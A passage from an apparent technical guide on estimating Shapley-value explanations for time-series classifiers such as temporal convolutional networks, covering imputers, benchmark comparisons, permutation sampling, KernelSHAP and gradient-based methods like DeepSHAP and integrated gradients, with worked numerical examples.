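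Someone debugging an activity classifier is in the loan applicant's position, and someone studying which movements precede a fall is in the biologist's. But the loan and gene experiments both used linear models, as did the phone-feature test by Janzing and colleagues. A linear model applies the same coefficients to impossible inputs as to real ones, so splicing doesn't distort its explanations. A TCN can behave differently on spliced windows, so its marginal values combine what it uses on real windows with how it reacts to spliced ones. Its conditional values also give credit to readings that are merely correlated with the ones it uses. Marginal replacement therefore answers the debugging question for a deep network only to the extent that the spliced windows resemble real ones.

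*Causal Shapley Values* offers another option for users who know how the features influence each other. The method credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction and separates its direct effect from its effect through other features. In a water plant, a pump could receive credit for the change it causes at a flow meter, but the meter would not receive credit for changes at the pump.

### How an imputer fills a window

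The simplest imputer assumes that all readings together follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. With v marking the visible cells and h the hidden ones, the hidden readings then have

mean μ_h + Σ_hv Σ_vv⁻¹ (x_v − μ_v) and covariance Σ_hh − Σ_hv Σ_vv⁻¹ Σ_vh.

If two standardised readings have a correlation of 0.8 and the visible one is 2, the imputer draws the hidden one from a Gaussian with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. For the phone window, the covariance matrix Σ has 664,128 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from about 10,000 overlapping windows. A single Gaussian also cannot represent separate clusters for standing and lying down.

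A variational imputer uses neural networks to learn the relationships between readings. During training, it hides random parts of real windows. One encoder receives the complete window and another receives only the visible part, and each produces a distribution over a short code. A decoder reconstructs the hidden readings from the code and the visible readings. The training penalises reconstruction errors and any difference between the two distributions, so the second encoder learns to approximate the first one's distribution from the visible readings alone. To fill a new gap, the imputer draws a code from the second encoder's distribution and decodes it, leaving the visible readings unchanged.

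A flow-based imputer gradually turns random noise into a plausible window. In training, it takes a noise sample x₀ and a real window x₁, forms the mixture (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ for a random t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To fill a gap, it follows the predicted directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. After each step, it resets the visible cells to the mixture of their starting noise and observed values at the current t, so that the hidden cells adjust to them.

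Frye and colleagues also propose training a network to estimate v(S) directly from the visible readings, without filling in the hidden ones. They found this more stable, but it is less flexible because the network learns the values for one classifier.

### MotionBench-XAI: imputers against exact answers

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) compares ten methods on skeleton motion and other multichannel recordings. Seven combine KernelSHAP with a different way of replacing hidden readings: zeros, means, readings copied from random or from similar sequences, and the Gaussian, variational and flow-based imputers. The other three are TimeSHAP and two versions of WindowSHAP. The players are four or five equal time segments, five or 17 joints, or every combination of a joint and a segment, for up to 68 players.

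Five artificial datasets have distributions simple enough that the researchers could calculate the correct fillings, and from them the correct Shapley values. Each sequence has 16 or 20 time steps, and its class depends on the average position of the first joint. In two of the datasets the sequences are periodic, like walking. The classifiers were a small network that takes segment averages as input, a one-dimensional convolutional network and a transformer. The researchers left out the convolutional network on the periodic datasets, where it overfitted the training set. On one of them, its accuracy was 94% in training and 36.5% in testing, compared with 33% for guessing.

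The main error score is one minus the correlation between estimated and correct values, so 0 is best. Each method was scored against the correct values for its own kind of replacement. The table shows two of the datasets, both with 17 strongly linked joints.

| Filling | Ordinary motion, segments | Ordinary motion, joints | Periodic motion, segments | Periodic motion, joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
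| Copied from random sequences | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variational | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Flow-based | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Draws from the true distribution | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

On periodic motion, the conditional imputers did badly with time segments as players and well with joints. If a sequence repeats, the visible cycles contain most of the information in the hidden one, so hiding any one segment removes little. The correct conditional values are then nearly equal, and small errors are enough to change their ranking. The same would probably happen with a steady walk in the phone data. Channels or sensors are therefore better players for computing conditional values on such a window.

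Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of players matters more than the choice of imputer, but their results support this mainly on the periodic data. On ordinary motion with time segments as players, replacing copied readings with the variational imputer lowered the error by 0.25. Keeping that imputer and switching the players from segments to joints lowered it by only another 0.03.

The ranking, including the variational imputer's lead, might differ if the benchmark averaged the classifier's outputs, as in the definitions above. Instead, it averages five fillings and runs the classifier once on the result. Averaging blurs footsteps that fall at different moments, as it does in an average background window, so even a perfect imputer may produce an unrealistic input. This procedure favors imputers whose fillings vary little, which is how the variational one could beat draws from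 the true distribution.

Copying values from similar sequences approximates conditional replacement and takes little compute, but it did not beat copying from random sequences in any of the 15 combinations of dataset and choice of players. When each joint in each segment was a separate player, the variational imputer did no better than random copying on two of the three non-periodic datasets and slightly worse on the third.

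The benchmark also measures how much the marginal and conditional definitions differ. Filling with zeros gives the exact marginal answer because the artificial data has a mean of zero. On the periodic skeletons, the error of this answer against the conditional one was 0.24 when the players were joints and 0.72 when they were joint-segment combinations. The choice of definition therefore affects a detailed heat map far more than it affects a ranking of joints.

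For real data, the researchers used recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking, 12-lead electrocardiograms and environmental sounds. These data have no correct attributions to compare against, so the researchers used two scores. One correlates the summed attributions of the hidden players with the drop in the classifier's output. The other removes players from the most to the least important and averages the drop. With time segments on the walking data, copying from random sequences scored best on the first (0.96 and 0.95 for two classifiers) and filling with means scored best on the second (0.29 and 0.35). Because each method removed players with its own imputer, the methods were in effect tested differently, and the scores are weak evidence for preferring one.

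### GRAIL: regenerating a region

GRAIL, the method by Menadjiev and colleagues that uses the named waves of a heartbeat as segments, first describes each segment by a few features, such as its average level, its slope, and the height and position of its main peak. To hide a feature, it replaces its value with one drawn from a reference group, by default recordings labelled normal. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, then generates a new stretch of signal that has the resulting features and joins smoothly to the readings on either side.

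The results look like heartbeats, but most of the filling is marginal because, by default, the generator draws feature values without regard to the visible ones. Only the joins depend on the neighbouring signal. The generator also fills each channel from that channel alone, so if it replaced a phone's gyroscope readings, the new ones would be smooth but could contradict the accelerometer.

GRAIL has a conditional option, but turning it on left every region's value unchanged to about 15 decimal places. The option uses visible features of the same region, and a fully hidden region has none. It can therefore change how a region's credit is divided among its features, but not which regions matter.

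### The Owen value

GRAIL treats features as players, groups them into regions, and divides the credit with the Owen value, a two-level version of the Shapley value for players who belong to blocks. The Owen value averages each player's contribution over only the orders in which the members of each block arrive consecutively.

In the earlier example, sensor A supplies cells a and b, sensor B supplies c, and the output is 1 only if all three are visible. Of the six possible orders, four keep a and b together: abc, bac, cab and cba. The last cell in each order raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the four orders gives 1/2 to c and 1/4 each to a and b. Sensor A's cells add up to 1/2, which is what the sensor gets as a single player, whereas their ordinary Shapley values add up to 2/3. A user can therefore report values for both sensors and cells, with each sensor's value equal to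 the sum of its cells' values.

Players can include inputs other than signals. In a test on 40 heart recordings, GRAIL included the patient's age and sex when explaining predictions of an enlarged heart muscle. Age was the most important player in 62.5% of the recordings, ahead of every part of the heartbeat. Adding channels makes explanations much slower to compute. Explaining one recording took 2.4 seconds with one lead and 94.4 seconds with three.

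### Scoring with realistic and neutral removal

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on convolutional classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the players' importance and the change in output when each player is removed. They calculated it once with GRAIL's generator filling the gap and once with a neutral splice. The table shows GRAIL's scores, using annotated regions where the data had them, next to the best score among the other twelve methods.

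| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated | Best other, regenerated | GRAIL, spliced | Best other, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Artificial signals with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heart recordings with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
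| Semiconductor sensor | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL wins on all six datasets when its own generator removes the evidence and loses on all six when a splice does. The paper says that GRAIL still wins on real data under neutral removal, but these figures do not support this. Explanations score better on tests that use the same kind of replacement they were computed with. Publishing both columns is useful because either one alone would have suggested a clear winner.

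### When the imputer is wrong

An imputer's mistakes, like a badly chosen background, do not show up in the sum of the attributions. In the example of the classifier that ignores the gyroscope, a correct imputer always fills in accelerometer movement when the gyroscope shows movement. Suppose a weaker one does so only 80% of the time. The value of the gyroscope alone falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the attributions change from 1/2 each to 0.7 for the accelerometer and 0.3 for the gyroscope. A reader would conclude that the accelerometer matters more, even though only the imputer has changed.

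Faults make such errors more likely, because an imputer trained on normal operation has to extrapolate when the visible readings come from a failing pump. Windows recorded during faults are also the ones operators most want explained.

Papillon and colleagues recommend that, before computing any attributions, users hide one player, let the imputer reconstruct it, and correlate the reconstruction with the true readings. They compare the result with two simpler guesses, one copied from the most similar visible channel and one made with everything hidden. On the electrocardiograms, the imputers reconstructed a missing lead with a correlation of about 0.95, compared with about 0 for both simpler guesses. For a missing time segment, the correlation was at most 0.10, because hiding a segment in all 12 leads leaves no readings from that time. An imputer can therefore suit one set of players but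 not another.

A high score on this check does not always mean that an imputer is good. On the walking data, the imputers scored 0.96 or more, but so did both simpler guesses, because everyone's gait was so similar. A low score can also occur because the gap is unpredictable, since even a perfect imputer would then produce plausible readings that don't match the recorded ones.

The imputer needs checking even when faithfulness scores are good. Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether the true readings fell within their generator's predicted range as often as they should. The calibration errors ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is perfect calibration, and were among the largest on the artificial signals, where GRAIL had one of its highest faithfulness scores. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, report a similar mismatch when gaps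 in a dataset are filled before training a model. The filling method that gave the most accurate predictions did not necessarily give the most accurate Shapley values.

If no imputer passes the check, Papillon and colleagues advise using marginal replacement and describing the results as marginal. An engineer can still prevent some of the worst splices without an imputer by grouping related channels into one player. For example, if the phone's total and body acceleration are in the same player, both always come from the same recording.

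## Estimating the values by re-running the classifier on masked windows

Suppose an engineer sorts the phone window's nine channels into total acceleration, body acceleration and rotation, and cuts each group into ten segments of 12 or 13 time steps. That gives 30 players and about 1.07 billion coalitions. With 50 background windows, exact Shapley values would take about 54 billion runs of the classifier, so the engineer has to estimate them from a sample. Two standard estimators, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, need only the classifier's outputs, so unlike gradient-based estimators, they work on any architecture.

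### Revealing the players in random order

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Hide all the players and record the classifier's average output over the background windows.
2. Put the players in a random order, called a permutation.
3. Reveal them one at a time in that order. After each one, run the classifier again and credit the change in average output to the player just revealed.
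4. Repeat with new permutations, and average each player's changes.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible permutations equals the true value. Shapley's formula weights i's contribution to S by the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order, so the expected change from revealing i is φ(i).

Efficiency holds in every run. The first change is the output with one player visible minus the output with none, the second is the output with two minus the output with one, and so on. Adding the changes cancels every intermediate output and leaves v(N) − v(∅). A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough. In the earlier game with two sensors, the changes in each order summed to 0.7, but neither order alone gave the true values.

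### What 30 players cost

Each permutation passes through 31 coalitions, from all players hidden to all visible. With 100 permutations and 50 background windows, one explanation requires 31 × 100 × 50 = 155,000 runs of the classifier, which take 15.5 seconds at 10,000 windows a second. Storing the outputs for the first and last coalitions, which are the same in every permutation, saves about 6% of these runs. TSHAP's two-player games took about 75 runs per background series, compared with 3,100 here.

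With all 1,152 cells as players, the same settings require 5.8 million passes, and the sample of permutations should also be larger. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that the number of permutations needed to keep every player's error below a fixed limit grows with the logarithm of the number of players. For 95% confidence, 1,152 players need about 1.5 times as many permutations as 30 players, and 56 times as many passes. The average value also shrinks by a factor of 38, so keeping the error equally small relative to the values would take even more passes.

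Running all 50 background windows through every permutation is also wasteful. With one randomly drawn background window, each permutation takes 31 passes, so 155,000 passes are enough for 5,000 permutations. The estimate stays unbiased because marginal Shapley values are averages over background windows. Suppose the permutation and the background window each add independent variation to a player's change, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.035 with 100 permutations and 50 shared windows, but 0.004 with 5,000 permutations that each draw their own window. Covert and Lee (2020) use the same idea in *Improving KernelSHAP* to explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They pair each sampled coalition with a random data point, and their estimates converge much faster than when they average over the data for every coalition.

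### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values at once by fitting a sum to the coalition values. It chooses φ(1) to φ(n) to minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]²,

where the inner sum runs over the players in S and the outer sum over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The values must also sum to v(N) − v(∅), which enforces efficiency. The weights are

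w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The weights are largest for coalitions in which almost everything is hidden or almost everything is visible. With 30 players, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/30 and a coalition of 15 about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. But there are 155 million coalitions of 15, so together they have about an eighth of the total weight of the 30 single-player coalitions.

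In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to their weights. According to *RelShap*, the software includes all coalitions of a given size when the budget allows and counts repeated draws in the regression. In a small sample, coalitions of the same size can easily end up with different weights by chance, so *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, corrects the weights.

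### Why hundreds of cells make the regression noisy

Each sampled coalition gives one equation. With 1,152 cells there are 1,151 unknowns, because the values must sum to a required total, which fixes the last one. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that the regression has a unique solution only if the sample contains at least 1,151 linearly independent coalitions.

A larger sample makes the solution unique but not necessarily accurate. A deep classifier's output is not a sum of separate cell contributions, and the interactions that a sum cannot fit act as noise. If they scatter the coalition values by 0.1 around the best fit, the standard error of each cell's value with 5,000 coalitions is roughly 0.006. If the total to divide is 0.9, the average cell value is 0.0008, about an eighth of that error. With 30 players and the same scatter, the standard error is about 0.004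 and the average value is 0.03, so the larger values are easy to tell apart.

Covert and Lee found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error on a census-income prediction came from sampling noise rather than bias. They derived a provably unbiased version, but it needed about 30 times as many samples on that dataset. A more useful change was to pair every sampled coalition with its complement, in which the visible and hidden players swap places. Across four tabular datasets, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average, ranging from 2.5 to 14.

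Neither estimator is always better. In a ten-player example by Mayer and Wüthrich, paired KernelSHAP was more accurate than paired permutation sampling for the same number of coalition evaluations. But permutation sampling has an advantage when some players do not interact with the rest. For example, if the gyroscope's ten segments interact only with each other, their estimated values sum to the correct total after a single permutation, even if the individual values are wrong. KernelSHAP lacks this property, which is a reason to prefer permutation sampling when the user will add up the values by sensor.

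### Pairing each permutation with its reverse

A simple way to reduce sampling error is to use each permutation twice, once forwards and once in reverse. A segment revealed early in one, when few readings are visible, is revealed late in the other, when most are. The *TempShap* method paper (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, October 2026) shows which part of the error this removes. Its proof splits the game into interactions, as in the comparison of sensors and cells above. Revealing a player adds every interaction whose other members are already visible.

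A player's own effect appears in full in every permutation. An interaction between two players goes to whichever comes second. Reversing the permutation makes the other player second, so each receives half on average, which is its Shapley share. If the game has only single and pairwise effects, one permutation and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this result, which the SHAP software's manual states without proof. Zhao and colleagues add that the variance of the paired estimate depends only on interactions among three or more players.

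Those larger interactions leave some error. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when three players are all visible, so each has a value of 1/3. Over one permutation and its reverse, a player's average change is 1/2 if it comes first or last and 0 if it comes in the middle. The variance of this average is 1/18, compared with 1/9 for two independent permutations. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* notes that pairing raises the variance if a player's changes in the two directions are positively correlated.

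TempShap explains forecasting error, not class scores. Its players are single cells, and it replaces each hidden cell with its channel's training mean. A coalition's value is minus the squared error of one forecast number, so a positive attribution means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. The method works only once the true outcome is available.

For a linear forecaster, the squared forecast error contains products of at most two cells' effects, so one pair of permutations should give exact values. Zhao and colleagues tested this and measured the gain for nonlinear networks. The table shows the estimation error relative to the size of the values, with the same number of runs for paired and independent permutations.

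| Data and forecaster | 1 pair | 2 independent | 32 pairs | 64 independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, linear | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Climate, LSTM | 0.224 | 0.601 | 0.042 | 0.107 |
| Electricity transformer, LSTM | 0.064 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Exchange rates, LSTM | 0.238 | 0.600 | 0.049 | 0.096 |
| Exchange rates, transformer network | 1.753 | 1.642 | 0.364 | 0.397 |

For the LSTM on the climate data, matching 32 pairs would require about 6.5 times as many independent permutations. For the transformer on exchange rates, pairing gave almost no improvement. The reference values were computed from 128 pairs, so they also contained some sampling error.

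The cell values were still improving at 64 pairs, but in eight of nine cases a single pair was enough to estimate the average position in time of the important readings to within a quarter of a time step. This is only weak evidence that summaries need few pairs, because most of the importance profiles were nearly flat, so their averages were bound to fall near the middle of the window.

The probability a classifier outputs probably contains more high-order interactions than these forecasting errors. Softmax creates them even if each player adds a fixed amount to the logits, and the network itself creates them if any one of five foot strikes is enough for its prediction. Pairing should therefore help more when the user explains a logit instead of a probability. The user can test for high-order interactions directly by comparing the values from several pairs with different starting permutations,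 which all match if the game has only single and pairwise effects.

Pairing may also help less when inputs are nearly redundant. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) divides a linear model's accuracy among its features. In that setting, pairing often more than doubled the speed of convergence, but it helped little when the features' covariance matrix was poorly conditioned, as it is when features nearly duplicate each other.

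### Training a network to predict the values

Permutation sampling needs a new set of classifier passes for every window. An amortised estimator instead trains a second network, the explainer, to return all of a window's Shapley values in one pass. If training takes 15.5 million passes and permutation sampling takes 155,000 per window, the explainer saves computation once there are more than 100 windows to explain.

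*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains the explainer on the squared error from KernelSHAP's regression. Each training step draws an input, a class and a coalition, compares v(S) − v(∅) with the sum of the explainer's values for the visible players, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. Training therefore doesn't require Shapley values computed in advance. To restore efficiency, the method divides any gap between the sum of all the values and the required total equally among the players. If 30 values sum to 0.84 and should sum to 0.90, each rises by 0.002.

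On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. By default, FastSHAP estimates v(S) with the kind of network Frye and colleagues proposed, which gives conditional values. A user who wants marginal values has to change this default.

Another option is to train the explainer on rough estimates. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that random noise in the training values only slows learning, although extreme noise can prevent it. But biased values would make the explainer learn the wrong function. Permutation sampling suits this approach because it is unbiased even with one permutation. Using one permutation and one background window for each of the 10,299 phone windows would take about 319,000 passes, roughly twice the number needed above to explain a single window.

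*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds the explainer into the classifier. The method first trains a transformer on windows with random time steps, channels or cells set to zero, then fine-tunes it with two outputs: the prediction and each cell's attribution. On four sensor datasets, the model generated explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times faster than TimeSHAP, with similar faithfulness scores. The scores were 0.688 and 0.650 on activity recognition, and 0.369 and 0.378 on brain recordings.

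Cheng and colleagues did not compare the attributions with exact Shapley values, and there is reason to doubt that they would match, because the training fits one set of cell values to three games, with time steps, channels and cells as players. Exact cell values generally do not add up to exact channel values, so one set cannot be exact for all three games. The approach also requires training a new classifier, so it cannot be used to explain an existing TCN.

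Running an amortised estimator again does not reduce its error. The error may be largest on rare faults, which contribute little to the training. An engineer can check for this error by running permutation sampling on a few dozen windows, including some with faults, and comparing the results with the estimator's.

### Reporting the error

Permutation sampling also provides a standard error for each player's value, which is the standard deviation of that player's changes divided by the square root of the number of permutations. With pairs, the user should average the two changes in each pair and treat the averages as independent observations. If 100 such averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.015 and the 95% interval is about ±0.03. With 30 players, one or two of these intervals will miss the true value on average.

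A user can check whether one player ranks above another by subtracting their changes within each pair and calculating the standard error of the difference. This accounts for the dependence between the two players' errors, which arises because the changes in each permutation must add up to the same total.

Because KernelSHAP does not produce separate changes in output to average, Covert and Lee estimate its variance by running it several times on smaller samples, then assuming that variance is inversely proportional to sample size. If runs with 1,000 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.02, a run with 16,000 should have one of about 0.005. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest values. If it is 5% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 25,000.

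These figures cover only the error from sampling permutations or coalitions, which can be a small part of the total. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same models and inputs, each time with 100 newly drawn background rows. For a transformer that predicts credit risk from ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, and the coalition budget was also 1,024, so KernelSHAP could include them all. The disagreement therefore almost certainly came from the background rows, and sampling more coalitions would not have reduced it.

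Replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages made repeated runs agree much better. But on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Agreement between runs that use the same simplified background is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

An engineer can separate the sources of variation by changing one at a time. Re-running the estimate with new permutations but the same players and background windows shows the sampling error. Re-running it with new background windows from the same population, and enough permutations to make the sampling error negligible, shows the background error. Both errors shrink with more computation. If each permutation draws its own background window, a single standard error covers both.

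Changing the players or the kind of background changes the quantity being estimated, so it makes sense to report the resulting differences separately from the interval. For example, a report might give the fourth rotation segment a value of 0.12 ± 0.03 from 100 pairs and 50 windows of level walking, with a range of 0.09 to 0.16 across five background samples. It could add that the segment ranked first but fell to second when the boundaries moved by half a segment.

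## Computing the values through the layers of a temporal convolutional network

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP use only the classifier's outputs, so they need thousands of runs to explain one window. An engineer who has the network can also use its weights and internal values. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can use these to give a value for each of the 1,152 cells in one backward pass per background window. These values only approximate Shapley values, and part of the error remains however long the computation runs. The network's connections also determine which readings can affect the output, which provides a check on any estimator.

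### How far back a TCN reaches

The residual block that Bai and colleagues describe has two dilated convolutions, each with weight normalisation, which stores a filter's length separately from its direction. Each convolution is followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and then by dropout, which blanks out whole series at random during training. The block then adds its input to the result and applies a final ReLU. If the input has a different number of series from the result, a convolution one step wide converts it before the addition. Only the dilated convolutions affect how far back the block reaches.

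A filter of width k and dilation d reaches back (k − 1)d steps, so a block with two of them reaches back 2(k − 1)d steps. If the dilation starts at 1 and doubles with each of L blocks, the dilations add up to 2^L − 1. The receptive field, including the current step, is therefore

R = 1 + 2(k − 1)(2^L − 1).

With k = 3 and L = 5, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 2 × 31 = 125 steps. Counting only one convolution per block would wrongly give 63. A classifier that keeps only the vector at the last step of the phone window uses steps 4 to 128. The 27 cells in the first three steps cannot affect its output, so their Shapley values are exactly zero with marginal replacement. With conditional replacement, their values can be nonzero because the cells carry information about later readings. A sixth block would extend the receptive field to 253 steps, which is longer than the window.

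Permutation sampling passes this check up to rounding error, because revealing one of the 27 cells never changes the output. KernelSHAP may give these cells small non-zero values, since its regression spreads sampling noise over all players. Any other non-zero value points to a mistake, such as a reversed time axis, a misaligned array of attributions, or a layer that computes statistics over the whole window. If the players are segments, the check applies only to a segment that lies entirely within the first three steps.

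The oldest readings in the receptive field usually have little effect on the output. Each block has ten routes, nine through combinations of filter positions and one through the shortcut, so five blocks have 100,000 routes in total, an average of 800 per time step. Step 4 has only one route, through the oldest weight in all ten convolutions, so a near-zero SHAP value there does not indicate a fault.

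### What pooling does to the check

If the classifier averages the vectors from all 128 steps, every reading enters at least one of them, so no cell in the attribution map has to be zero. With five blocks, a reading at step 1 enters 125 vectors, but one at step 100 enters only 29. A map that fades towards the end of the window may therefore partly reflect the architecture.

If a single linear layer follows the average, the engineer can run a different check. The logit is then the mean of 128 logits, one for each time step, and by linearity its attributions are the mean of the attributions for those 128 logits. The engineer can explain the logit at step 60 alone and check that every reading after step 60 gets an attribution of zero, as it must.

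Average pooling also limits which readings can interact. With two blocks and k = 3, the receptive field is 13 steps. Two foot strikes 25 steps (half a second) apart never enter the same vector, so their effects on the logit add up. Five blocks remove this limit for most pairs of readings in the window, and softmax removes it for any network if the user explains a probability instead of a logit.

### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

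*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between f(x) and f(b) for one background window b. DeepLIFT runs both windows through the network and records how much each unit's value differs between them. Working back from the output, it then gives each unit a multiplier, which is the unit's contribution to the output difference divided by the unit's own difference. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it is calculated over the whole change from b to x. To find the multiplier for a reading, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path from that reading to the output and adds the products.

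For a convolution, the multiplier is the filter's weight. For a ReLU, it is the change in output divided by the change in input, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule. If the input rises from −1 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 3 and the multiplier is 0.75. If the input hardly changes, the ratio becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead. A residual addition passes the same multiplier back through both branches, and the results are added at the block's input. Averaging over 128 steps scales the multiplier by 1/128.

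Suppose a gyroscope reading is 2 above its background value and enters a filter with a weight of 0.5. The ReLU after the filter has a multiplier of 0.75, and the multiplier from there to the logit is 0.4. This route contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 to the reading's attribution. The contributions over all routes and cells sum to f(x) − f(b).

DeepSHAP repeats this for many background windows and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's original version ran DeepLIFT once, against the average input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that for a nonlinear model, the attributions must be computed for each background separately and then averaged, because marginal Shapley values are averages of the Shapley values for single backgrounds. The paper also proves that the result is exact if every layer is linear, but any useful TCN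 has nonlinear layers.

With 100 background windows, DeepSHAP needs only 100 backward passes, while the 30-player example above took 155,000 runs of the classifier. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a model that recognises handwritten zeros, in which a convolutional network passes its features to a tree ensemble. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that only re-run the model. Removing the pixels it ranked highest changed the prediction about as much as removing those ranked highest by a sampler based on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, and more than removing those ranked highest by KernelSHAP.

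DeepLIFT runs the network only on the recorded window and the recorded background, never on a mixture of the two. If the network responds abnormally to such mixtures, exact marginal Shapley values include that response and DeepSHAP may miss it. When DeepSHAP disagrees with the exact values, it has misestimated the Shapley value, but it may still explain correctly what the network does with real data.

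Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the logit instead of the probability. In their example, a sigmoid turns the sum of two inputs into a probability, which is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. With inputs of 50 and 0, the first input gets a contribution of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input's contribution halves even though its value has doubled. They also subtract a cell's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, so a cell that raises all the logits equally gets zero.

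### Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated gradients replaces special rules with ordinary gradients, computed at many points on the straight line from b to x. The attribution for cell i is

φ(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

At α = 0.5, the network receives the average of the two windows. This avoids the jumps of a spliced window, but an average of two walks is not a real recording either.

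GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, averages over background windows as well:

φ(i) = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + α(x − b) ) ],

where each sample draws one window b from the background data and one α between 0 and 1. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced the method, points out that it removes a choice that integrated gradients requires, which is the single baseline. The user still has to choose the background data. Because the formula is an average, small batches of samples also give usable estimates during training.

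Captum's GradientSHAP adds Gaussian noise to the input before drawing each point, which can change the attributions. In the toy example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both gave the first feature −0.59. GradientSHAP gave it −0.15, using four samples, noise of standard deviation 0.09 and backgrounds very close to zero. The results differed because, with the example's weights, one ReLU had an input of about −0.04, so the noise could easily switch it on. Yet for that input, each sample's attributions summed to within 0.0084 of the expected difference. On a phone, noise of 0.09 could swamp a small body-acceleration reading, so an engineer who wants the formula above should set the noise to zero.

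### A filter that detects a rise

Suppose a filter subtracts the previous reading, x₂, from the current one, x₁, and a ReLU keeps only rises:

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Let x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a background of zeros. The output is 0 with neither reading visible, 2 with only x₁, 0 with only x₂, and 1 with both. Revealing x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Revealing x₂ changes the output by 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its value is −0.5.

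DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the contributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The difference is positive all along this line, so the gradients are always 1 and −1, and the contributions are again 2 and −1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
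| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

All four rows sum to 1, so passing the sum check does not prove that the individual values are correct. More gradient samples would not help, because GradientSHAP converges to 2 and −1 here. Both faster methods fail to account for the coalition in which x₂ is visible without x₁, where the ReLU is off and x₂ cannot lower the output.

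The size of the error depends on the background. Suppose the filter reads total acceleration along the vertical axis, with readings of 1.1 g and 1.0 g. With a background of zeros, the exact values are 0.6 and −0.5, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give 1.1 and −1.0, even though the output is only 0.1. If both background readings are 1.0 g, every method gives 0.1 and 0. A background near the usual level of the signal can therefore improve the approximation as well as the comparison.

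Adding the values for the two readings removes the error in this example, since they always total 1. That helps when a filter compares neighbouring readings within one segment or channel. But a first-layer filter mixes all nine channels. If x₁ came from the accelerometer and x₂ from the gyroscope, the sensor totals would still be 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

### When RevealCancel helps

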